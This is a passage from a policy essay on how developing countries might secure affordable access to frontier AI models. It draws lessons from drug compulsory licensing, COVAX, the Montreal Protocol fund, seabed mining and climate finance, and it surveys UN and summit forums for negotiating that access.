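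Ministers adopted the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) in Doha a month later. It confirmed that each member may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency. These were mostly existing rights, but governments could now use them with less fear of a lawsuit. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, an article in a trade law journal, credits the result to a coalition that developing countries kept together throughout the talks.

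### Brazil's licence for efavirenz

Brazil gives HIV treatment free to everyone who needs it. In 2007 about 75,000 Brazilians took efavirenz, for which the American company Merck charged the government $1.59 a pill. Thailand was paying Merck about $0.65. Merck offered Brazil a 30% discount, but the government turned it down and in May issued a compulsory licence for public non-commercial use. It bought an Indian generic version at about $0.46 a pill and paid Merck a royalty of 1.5%. The saving was roughly:

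75,000 × 365 × ($1.59 − $0.46) = $31 million a year

That agrees with the figure of about $30 million in *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. Two later cases involve dolutegravir, a newer HIV drug:

| Country and year | Drug | Price before | Price after | Fall | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2007 | Efavirenz | $1.59 a pill | $0.46 a pill | 71% | Compulsory licence |
| Brazil, 2016 | Dolutegravir | $5.10 a pill | $1.50 a pill | 71% | Negotiation |
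| Colombia, from 2024 | Dolutegravir | 410,000 pesos | 14,000 pesos | 97% | Compulsory licence and joint buying |

Brazil did as well by negotiating in 2016 as it had by issuing a compulsory licence in 2007. *Antiretroviral treatment, government policy and economy of HIV/AIDS in Brazil* puts the saving on that first purchase at about $139 million. The company knew that Brazil had overridden a patent before, and the threat of a compulsory licence can be enough to win concessions. According to *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19*, about twenty countries have issued such licences or openly considered them, and some received a discount or a voluntary licence just by raising the possibility.

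The Colombian figures come from *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* (2026), by Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues, most of whom work for a foundation that defended the licence in court. Even if they overstated the 97% fall somewhat, it would still be large. Colombia bought the generic through the Pan American Health Organization's Strategic Fund, which combines the orders of many countries. The licence made the purchase legal, and the fund gave Colombia access to a low price that others had already obtained.

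Brazil had also strengthened its bargaining position over years by making unpatented drugs at home and buying centrally for the whole country. *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* reports that from 1998 to 2004 patient numbers grew 2.5-fold while spending per patient fell by more than 73%. The decline stopped after 2005, partly because patients needed newer drugs. A government that wins a discount on one AI model would face the same problem when a newer model replaces it, but within months rather than years.

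Opinions differ on how much the rules have helped. *Balancing intellectual monopoly privileges and the need for essential medicines* argues that few developing countries have used them, because the necessary administration can cost more than $1.5 million and because trade agreements with rich countries add restrictions. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) nevertheless counted 100 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments issued or considered compulsory or government-use licences. Most concerned HIV, where patients were well organised, Indian companies made generics and donors were willing to pay for them.

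### One order for Rwanda

A compulsory licence is of little use to a country without a drug factory, and Article 31 discourages other countries from producing for it. In 2003, WTO members therefore agreed to let a country make a medicine under a compulsory licence solely for export to a country that could not make its own. The rule later became Article 31bis.

Canada passed a law to use the WTO rule in May 2004. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted a three-in-one HIV pill from the Canadian company Apotex, which received its licence that September. The first pills left Canada a year later and the rest in 2009, about 15.6 million tablets in total, enough to treat 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said it would not export under the same law again, and no other country is known to have received medicine under the rule. In 2021 Bolivia asked for COVID-19 vaccines from another Canadian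 company, which never obtained a licence.

*Canada's implementation of the Paragraph 6 Decision* blames a complicated application, a short list of eligible medicines, and limits on re-export that kept countries from ordering in bulk. *Canada and access to medicines in developing countries* adds that the officials in charge seem to have cared more about patents and relations with the United States than about cheap drugs. Most of these faults lay in Canada's law. Article 31bis itself has a provision that helps joint buyers. It applies to regional trade agreements in which at least half the members are least developed countries, as the UN defines them. A member that makes or imports a medicine under a compulsory licence can export it to other developing members with the same health problem.

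WTO members were also slow during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending patents, trade secrets and some other rights for vaccines, treatments and tests. In June 2022, members agreed to a much narrower decision, which allows developing countries to authorise the production of patented COVID-19 vaccines for five years and export any quantity of them. The decision does not cover treatments or tests, or require anyone to reveal a trade secret. By then, manufacturers had more vaccine than they could sell, and no country is known to have used the decision. The talks took 20 months, and a frontier model would be out of date by the end of such a period.

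### A duty to encourage technology transfer

Article 66.2 of TRIPS looks closer to what countries negotiating for AI access want. It requires rich members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, so that those countries can create a "sound and viable technological base". Malawi counts as a least developed country, but Kenya does not.

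The article does not specify how large the incentives must be or what they must achieve, so a government can comply even if no company responds. Since 2003, rich members have had to report each year on what they do. Suerie Moon (2008) examined 292 programmes in reports from 1999 to 2007 and found that only 22% involved technology transfer aimed at the least developed WTO members. Many of the others were general aid or served a wider group of countries. No government has brought a WTO case to enforce the duty, and such a case would be hard to win. As with the promise of peaceful nuclear technology, suppliers could do very little and still not clearly break their promise.

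A least developed country could still use Article 66.2 to ask for something specific, such as a tax credit for American companies that train its engineers or provide it with computing power. It would be asking the United States to keep an existing promise, which is easier than asking for a new one. But the article would not override an export control.

### Generic drugs and the Medicines Patent Pool

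In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's HIV treatment for $350. This was legal because India had used the extra time TRIPS gave it and did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. The Global Fund and an American aid programme then began to pay for treatment on a large scale. With predictable orders, several Indian companies could invest in production and compete for sales. In 2003 the Clinton Foundation used the expected volume to negotiate prices below $140 a year.

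Once India began to grant such patents, generic manufacturers needed another way to supply newer drugs. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, asks patent owners for voluntary licences and passes them on to generic manufacturers. The licences list the countries where the manufacturers may sell. Each manufacturer can deal with one organisation and serve a market large enough to justify a factory, while the patent owner can still charge high prices in rich countries.

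The Medicines Patent Pool obtained a licence for dolutegravir in 2014. Three years later, two Indian companies agreed to sell a daily pill combining it with two other drugs for about $75 per patient a year in 92 countries. The licence did not cover Brazil or Colombia, and Brazil was paying $1.50 a pill, or about $548 per patient a year, for dolutegravir alone. Drug companies were willing to allow cheap generics where they had few paying customers, but not in larger middle-income markets. AI developers would probably make a similar distinction, so Indonesia and Brazil should not expect the price that Malawi gets.

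### COVAX in 2021

COVAX was the largest attempt at joint buying during the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy vaccines for countries at all income levels. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

Rich countries had signed vaccine contracts earlier and with more money. Anthony So and Joshua Woo (2020) calculated that by mid-November 2020, high-income countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved 51% of the doses sold in advance. Some of these countries also joined COVAX, but they kept the priority that their own contracts gave them.

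COVAX also relied on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, for most of its early supply. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November. COVAX had a contract with the company, as foreign customers did with Anthropic in June 2026, but these contracts did not bind the companies' home governments.

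Local production did not guarantee supply either. In 2021 a plant in South Africa bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and shipped millions of doses to Europe while most South Africans were still unvaccinated. The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished rules on sharing doses are largely a response to these failures. For the same reason, if a regional data centre in Nairobi runs a frontier model, the contract should state how much of the centre's capacity is reserved for customers in the region.

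### Why a licence would not unlock a closed model

Patent pools for AI, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed, would help little, because the main obstacle is that developers keep model weights secret. Google's patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, has not stopped competitors from using that design. Even if Ghana issued a compulsory licence for every patent behind Claude Fable 5.2, it could not run the model without the weights.

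In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but other companies still lacked the methods to manufacture its mRNA vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, made a small amount of a similar vaccine by early 2022 without Moderna's help, but that version never reached the market. By contrast, AstraZeneca shared its methods with the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses in 2021.

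Article 39 of TRIPS also protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Private model weights meet all three conditions. Article 31 allows compulsory licensing of patents, but TRIPS has no equivalent provision for secrets. A government could pass its own law requiring disclosure, but its courts could not easily enforce it against files held on a server in the United States, and the source-code and technology clauses in recent US trade agreements forbid many such requirements.

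A voluntary pool for weights would also be riskier for developers than patent licensing is for drug companies. If someone diverts a box of pills from Uganda to Germany, the patent owner loses one sale, but any number of people can use copied weights, so a developer could not rely on a list of permitted countries. Copied weights also work immediately on suitable computers, whereas a vaccine maker needs months to learn a new process.

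Compulsory licences would do little to help developing countries obtain advanced chips. Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement allows them for semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct, and hardly any developing country could manufacture an advanced chip even with a licence.

Article 40 may be more useful. It lets governments act against abusive licence terms, such as a requirement that the customer hand over exclusive rights to any improvements. If Rwanda's health ministry paid to adapt a model with its own data and the contract gave the developer exclusive rights to the result, a competition authority might be able to forbid that term. The developer would still not have to release the original weights.

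### Open-weight models as generics

No company can lawfully copy a closed model the way Cipla copied patented drugs. The nearest method is distillation, which developers' terms of use generally prohibit when the aim is to build a competing model. But open-weight models put pressure on prices much as Cipla's drugs did. In the AISI tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was similar in 2001, when the patented HIV drugs cost 29 to 43 times as much as Cipla's version.

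A generic pill contains the same medicine as the original, but an open-weight model is a different product from the proprietary model it competes with and may fail at harder tasks. Competition from open-weight models should therefore lower the price of using AI for ordinary office work much more than the price of the best model. OpenAI charges a quarter as much for Sol as for Astra, which fits that pattern.

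### The arithmetic of a joint order

Joint purchasing carries over to AI better than the other methods that worked for medicines, because it doesn't require access to model weights or anyone's patents. It lowers the price partly by spreading the cost of making a sale across buyers. In a hypothetical example, running a model costs the developer 30 cents for each dollar of list price. Lawyers, security checks and support add $5 million a year for each contract with a single government, or $10 million a year for a joint contract.

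| Buyer | Bill at list price | Developer's cost | Lowest price that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | $4 million | $6.2 million | 155% of list price |
| One medium-sized country | $20 million | $11 million | 55% of list price |
| Ten of each, buying together | $240 million | $82 million | 34% of list price |

Buying alone, the small country would have to accept the standard online terms, because the developer would not write a special contract for it. In the joint order, it can get the same discount as everyone else. How close the price comes to 34% depends on competition. The developer has a strong reason to bid low if a rival with a nearly equal model might win the whole order.

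A seller also loses more revenue by refusing a larger order. Twenty governments that each spent $80 million a year, the earlier estimate for a million public employees, would together pay $1.6 billion, about 8% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* estimates that low- and middle-income countries spend $5.4 trillion a year on public purchases of all kinds. That figure appears to include China, and without China the total would be nearer $3 trillion. AI is still a small part of this spending, but a thousandth of the lower total would be $3 billion.

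Joint buying was easier for medicines than it would be for AI, for two reasons. Donors paid for much of the HIV treatment, whereas most governments would have to buy AI from their own budgets. Drug companies could also build more factories to meet a large order, while an AI developer that is short of chips can sell the same computing time to someone else at full price. A joint buyer could partly overcome this second problem by committing to buy a minimum amount for two or three years, which would give the developer time to add capacity.

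### What the US government pays

The best-documented joint purchase of hosted AI is within a single country, the United States, where the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA 2025). When the introductory offer ended, GSA agreed on a 50% discount on use of the models for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, so a small town gets the same discount as the Pentagon. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list from November 2026, also lists Claude at 40% off until January 2029 and Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027.

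At these discounts, the $80 million bill would fall to $48 million with Claude or $40 million with ChatGPT. Because the American terms are public, a group of developing countries can ask for the same terms. The developers might answer that the US government is a special customer because it also regulates them. GSA estimates its savings from AI agreements at about $1.4 billion for 3.5 million employees, or $400 each, but does not say how many agencies would have paid the full price without the discount.

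The introductory deals probably also weakened the government's bargaining position. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes a GSA official, Laura Stanton, who argues that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, replies that it lost leverage by accepting nearly free access, because employees came to depend on the tools before anyone had agreed on the later price. Both are probably right, so a joint buyer should fix the renewal price before the free period begins and keep some employees using a competitor's model.

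American local governments have tried other forms of cooperation. Under a Texas programme called TXShare, one public body runs the competition and others can use the resulting contracts without holding their own. It received 108 bids and chose 77 suppliers (Andrews, 2025, *New AI contracts available to US local governments*). A similar marketplace opened as a pilot in May 2026 (Andrews, 2026, *New pilot helps cities procure AI cooperatively*). Members of the GovAI Coalition keep their separate contracts but set common standards for suppliers, which Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* describes as a way to use their combined spending power. Small countries might find it easiest to start with common standards, since no one has to hand over money.

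### Proposals without a buyer

No group of developing countries appears to be buying frontier-model access jointly yet. A task force report from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2025) called for aligned procurement and shared regional oversight, and noted that the Caribbean Community had no AI instrument of its own. In November 2026 the prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, proposed that the 56 Commonwealth countries share data centres and jointly negotiate with technology companies, according to The Tribune's *PM Davis* (2026). He asked the other leaders to commission a detailed plan, so any purchase is a long way off.

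Rich countries have not gone much further. T7 recommended that the G7 adopt common procurement guidelines that developing countries could also meet. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a public-private body to spread access to frontier models and compared it to Gavi and the Global Fund, but nobody has created one. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), which grew out of the Clinton Foundation's work on HIV drug prices, has a working group on buying AI for health systems, but its task is to write guidance. *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) found more declarations than institutions in the region. Bhutan is building a national AI platform that will at first run on foreign companies' APIs, so it would be a natural member of a buying group if one existed.

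Separate offers to individual governments can make joint negotiation harder. *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* (Vota, 2026) calls for African governments to negotiate together and gives the example of Horizon 1000, a $50 million project by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, and the public documents do not explain where patients' data will be processed, who will keep any adapted model, or who will pay after the project ends. A joint buyer could insist on answers, but Rwanda's patients would have to wait while twenty governments agreed on what to ask, so it is understandable that a health minister would accept a separate offer.

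Governments can prepare for joint buying by first combining their own ministries' orders. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) reports that central agencies increasingly negotiate AI contracts for all departments, mostly for ready-made tools such as writing assistants. These tools vary little between countries, so they are suitable for a joint order.

A buying group could avoid COVAX's dependence on one supplier by dividing its order among an American developer, a Chinese developer and a regional company that runs open-weight models. In the invented example, three contracts would cost $20 million a year more than one and raise the lowest acceptable price from 34% to about 43% of the list price. That would still be cheaper than buying separately, and another order like Lutnick's would interrupt only part of the group's supply.

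## Being paid to join: ozone, seabed mining and climate

Even when poor governments buy jointly on good terms, they still have to pay. In negotiations over ozone, seabed mining and climate, developing countries instead asked richer ones for money or technology in return for joining a treaty. The ozone treaty gave them a fund that still pays out after more than 30 years. The law of the sea gave them a right to mining technology, but they had to give up that right before anyone used it. Under the climate treaties, they have received a good deal of money, though less than they expected, and very little technology.

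### How India and China held out over ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut CFCs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had a ten-year grace period. But the treaty contained little about who would pay for the change, and India and China refused to join.

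Neither country used much of these gases yet, but together they had more than a third of the world's people, many of whom would soon want refrigerators. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double world CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the original terms. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, so they could keep making CFCs without anyone's permission. Rich countries had a lot to lose. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring Americans more than $3 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion.

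Members amended the Montreal Protocol in London in June 1990. The new text, printed in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing members' "agreed incremental costs", the extra money they had to spend to comply. If a refrigerator factory spent $1 million on new equipment and saved $200,000 as a result, the extra cost would be $800,000. The costs the fund could pay included retraining, patents and royalties.

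Four other terms made the fund more dependable than most aid:

- Rich members paid fixed shares based on their UN dues, with the American share capped at 25%, and the money had to be additional to their other aid.
- Developing countries held seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that ran the fund. If the committee could not reach consensus, a decision needed a majority of each group as well as two-thirds of all votes.
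- The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became members.
- A developing country that could not meet its targets because the money or technology had not arrived could notify the other members. They could not start proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem.

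The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993, and they planned a later ban on imports of products containing CFCs. This mattered to China, which wanted to keep exporting refrigerators. India worried more about fairness and about depending on foreign chemicals. Roughly two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government could hardly find. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger concludes that the payments and the threat to trade together persuaded them.

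### What the ozone fund paid

By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had disbursed $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The pledges average about $147 million a year. Dialogue Earth reports that Chinese companies had received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total at the time, and that every country now belongs to the protocol. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

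The money came slowly at first. In the 1990s the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million of the roughly $2 billion it expected for the whole phase-out. But donors have kept renewing the fund. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, of which about $429 million came from the previous period. In 2025 the fund approved 286 projects, worth $138 million in all, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

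### The $25 million quote

India had more trouble with technology than with money. Its refrigerator makers needed a substitute gas, and the leading candidate was HFC-134a, which a few Western chemical companies knew how to make. Indian firms estimated that the technology was worth at most $8 million, but a supplier quoted $25 million. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* reports that the technology's owners also demanded majority ownership of the Indian firms through joint ventures. The London text required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on "fair and most favourable conditions", but this did not help much because the companies that owned the technology were not members.

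The fund could in principle pay for patents, but *The gas game*, in the magazine Down To Earth, says that it refused to and that developing countries therefore chose HCFCs, cheaper gases that harm ozone less than CFCs do. They later had to phase those out as well. *Resolving the IPR Issue During HFC Phase-Down* (2016), from CSE, the Delhi research group that founded the magazine, says the fund did pay small amounts for a few patent projects. The Indian company SRF eventually developed its own way of making HFC-134a.

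*Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), by IGSD, a Washington environmental institute, argues that patents were never much of an obstacle. Rich countries switched first, so patents had often expired by the time developing countries had to follow. Some owners also gave licences away, as the Japanese company Daikin did for one gas. Both accounts fit the evidence, because firms could usually get the technology cheaply if they waited, but not soon enough to compete for exports in the 1990s.

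The same is true of AI, except that the wait is shorter. A ministry that can use a model a few months behind the frontier doesn't need a treaty to get one. A fund would have to help countries get the newest models, but the ozone bargain helped least with the newest technology.

### The seabed technology that nobody had to hand over

In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to start collecting metal-rich lumps of rock from the deep ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international mining company, the Enterprise, to work there alongside private firms. Private miners had to promise to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the technology on the open market. They had to make the same promise to developing countries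 that planned to mine a reserved site. Countries that joined the convention also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

Developing countries had won a stronger promise than anything in the ozone treaty, because it bound the companies themselves through their mining contracts. But President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because it forced the transfer of private technology. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Several industrial states passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed among themselves not to license overlapping sites. They also still benefited from most of the convention's shipping rules, which they regarded as customary law that applied to everyone, so they lost almost nothing by staying out.

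In November 1993 the convention received the last of the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all of them from developing countries. It was about to take effect without the states that had the mining technology and would have paid most of the budget. In July 1994, after four years of informal talks, governments adopted an agreement that cancelled the compulsory transfer of mining technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would instead have to buy it on the open market or form joint ventures. If that failed, the International Seabed Authority could ask mining companies and their governments to cooperate. Germany, Britain and Japan then joined, but the United States still has not.

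Developing countries gave up less in the concession than it seems, because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining had still not begun by 2025. They also kept a right to reserved sites. A company that applies for a site normally has to identify two areas of equal value, and the authority reserves one for the Enterprise or developing countries. Nauru and Tonga have used this right to sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, which therefore gets much of the benefit.

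For AI, a reserved share of capacity seems more likely to survive than a forced transfer of weights, though the agreement should specify who may use that capacity. The seabed case also shows how little a treaty can do about a powerful country that hasn't joined it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

### Climate promises and what arrived

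The UN climate convention of 1992 borrowed much from the ozone treaty. Rich members promised to finance developing countries' extra costs and to take "all practicable steps" to promote the transfer of clean technology. The convention states that how much developing countries do will depend on whether rich ones keep those promises.

In 2010 members created a Technology Mechanism, made up of a policy committee and the Climate Technology Centre. The centre answers governments' requests for advice, typically with help worth up to $250,000, such as a feasibility study or a plan for more efficient cooling. It doesn't buy patents or build power stations. It has run on roughly $10 million a year, mostly from voluntary donations. At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, members adopted seven decisions on technology. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP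 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, consider the decision about which organisation would host the centre the most significant.

Developing countries did get clean technology, but mostly by buying it from Chinese factories that had made it cheap. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the total capacity of its power stations, and no treaty body arranged it. Open-weight models could spread in much the same way.

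Climate finance has been larger and more contentious. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, calculates that they reached that target in 2022 and that loans made up most of the public money. The current goal is $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries argue that the 2015 Paris Agreement legally obliges rich countries to provide finance, but the agreement does not specify how much each country owes. *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* (Raman, 2026) sets out the developing countries' position in detail.

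In Antalya, developing countries secured two more years of talks on climate finance, with workshops and an annual report. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, calls this a big win against firm resistance, which is a sign of how slowly the talks move. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that members could not agree on an overall pact or on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. The separate fund for climate disasters set aside $20 million after Nepal's floods of August 2026, less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery.

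### Which of the ozone conditions AI meets

The ozone treaty had four advantages that the other two lacked, at least in combination.

| Condition | Ozone | Seabed mining | Climate | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich states needed the holdouts | Yes | No | Large emitters only | A few countries |
| Costs were countable and modest | Yes, about $147 million a year | Unclear, as nobody was mining | No, hundreds of billions a year | For safety work, yes; for access, no |
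| Substitutes existed | Yes, though often patented | Metals from mines on land | For electricity, yes; less so for steel or flights | Open-weight models, for most office work |
| Non-members lost trade | Yes | No | No | A supplier state outside would lose little |

Under the ozone treaty, India and China were paid to forgo CFCs they had not yet made. A country with few advanced chips today could likewise bargain over the data centres it might have in ten years. However, India could build a CFC factory by itself, whereas it needs imported chips for a large AI cluster, and the US government can refuse to license their export. Supplier states currently need the cooperation of only a few developing countries, such as Malaysia, on AI safety, though they would need more if they imposed strict limits at home.

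**Counting the costs.** The ozone fund could price each factory conversion, and the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates the total before each three-year budget, most recently in a May report (TEAP, 2026). Paying for AI access has no natural end, because a country that gets this year's best model will want next year's too. A negotiator can get round this by asking an AI fund to pay for specific duties. Suppose a treaty required members to test frontier models in their own languages, and each national team needed $2 million a year: $900,000 for 15 staff, $600,000 for use of the models and $500,000 for computers and travel. A hundred such teams would cost $200 million a year, not far above what donors have pledged for ozone. The fund would then cover access to the models as part of the cost of complying with the treaty.

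DuPont and other large chemical companies made CFCs but were also well placed to sell the replacements, so a ban was good business for them. Frontier developers would similarly gain from a fund that bought hosted access to their models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, said at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that AI needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries. Frontier developers would have no such commercial reason to support a fund that only bought chips to run open-weight models, although American chipmakers might.

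**Losing trade by staying out** is the hardest condition to meet. The ozone treaty's trade penalties pushed India and China to join because rich countries imposed them. Developing countries now want to bind the United States and China, and they could not credibly threaten either with a trade ban. A rich country or bloc with a large market might do so for them. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. The EU could enforce a requirement like this, but it would presumably write the terms to protect Europeans, so developing countries would have to ask it to include terms on access to AI models.

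Donors will probably object to the comparison. In London in 1990, a major potential contributor insisted that the ozone fund should not be a precedent for other negotiations, and the amended treaty contains a similar disclaimer. The disclaimer has no legal effect on an AI treaty, but it suggests that donors knew then how attractive the model would be.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Because the options had to be voluntary, his proposals could not include the ozone fund's best feature, required contributions from developed countries.

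Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises options that include donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, joint financing with development banks, bonds that donors would repay later, and debt relief for governments that spend the savings on AI capacity. Grants could depend on results. The bonds might make money available sooner, but investors would want firm pledges from donors.

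In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-check of his remarks in Barbados, records that he was still calling the fund "proposed" in November. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged a specific amount. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will also need a new advocate.

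The fund may not buy access to models at all. The United Nations text of the New Delhi speech lists skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Affordable computing power could cover cloud credits or chips for open-weight models, but the list does not include subscriptions to a frontier model. The fund, as described, also would not oblige a developer to sell or a supplier state to allow the sale.

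If donors did provide $3 billion, it would come to about 55 cents for each person in developing countries, not counting China. Spread over five years, it would be $600 million a year. Using the earlier estimates for public employees, that could pay for:

- the best model for 7.5 million employees, or
- a cheaper model such as Sol for 30 million.

India's public sector alone could use up most of the second figure. Once the money was spent, the employees would depend on whatever their governments could afford.

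Spending the $3 billion on shared computers looks better. Half of it would buy about 50,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each, leaving the rest for buildings, electricity and engineers. Five regional centres could have 10,000 chips apiece, which is plenty for running open-weight models and adapting them to local languages. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for similar regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The chips would still need American export licences and would be out of date within a few years.

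A technology centre like the one set up for climate would be much cheaper and easier to establish. Guterres said in New Delhi that governments had already responded to his call for a network of AI capacity-building centres. With $10 million a year, such a network could answer 40 requests a year at $250,000 each. It might usefully help Malawi compare models or check a developer's contract before signing, but it could not give Malawi anything that the developer refused to sell.

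Developing countries may have a better chance with the safety framework that Guterres asked governments in Barbados to develop within a year. His outline includes common testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can carry out the measures. If the framework creates duties, developing countries could ask for the London terms: fixed contributions from rich members, half the votes on spending, and no penalty for a country that falls short because it never received the promised access. Otherwise, there will be no extra costs to cover, and developing countries will again have to ask for donations.

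## Choosing a forum and building a coalition

The ozone fund grew out of an existing treaty whose rich members wanted more countries to join. Developing countries that want access to AI still have to find a forum in which to negotiate it. They can judge each forum by who takes part, including whether the United States or China does, whether its agreements can be binding, and what the participants have offered so far.

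### The United Nations

Developing countries hold about two-thirds of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, enough to pass almost any resolution on AI. But resolutions do not oblige a state to supply anything, so supplier states have found it easy to sponsor generous ones. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution that encouraged help for developing countries, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on building AI capacity, also by consensus.

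The United States has since turned against UN work on AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. When the General Assembly appointed its 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

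The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Those countries can now use the Dialogue to state what they want, but governments set it up to exchange views, not to negotiate commitments.

In November the UN and Barbados held their AI safety summit in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua, the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity. The call is not binding, and the participants' proposal for shared regional chips does not appear to have a donor yet.

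The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the more specific demand that a government be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and told the summit that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Developers might accept the emergency cut-off fairly easily, since they can already cut off their own models. It would protect Barbados from a dangerous model but would not guarantee continued access to a useful one.

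A majority in the UN General Assembly can start treaty talks over American objections. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60 to start talks on a cybercrime treaty. The talks took five years, and the United States did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in October 2025. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, still has no nuclear-armed member. If developing countries pushed through an access treaty by vote, the states that control the models would probably stay out too. Developing countries have a better chance with the safety framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown, because some rich states also want it.

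### The New Delhi declaration

Both supplier states, the United States and China, took part in India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They were among the 88 countries and organisations that adopted the New Delhi Declaration, and three more had joined within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration promotes voluntary, non-binding principles, which helps to explain why the two rivals could both accept it.

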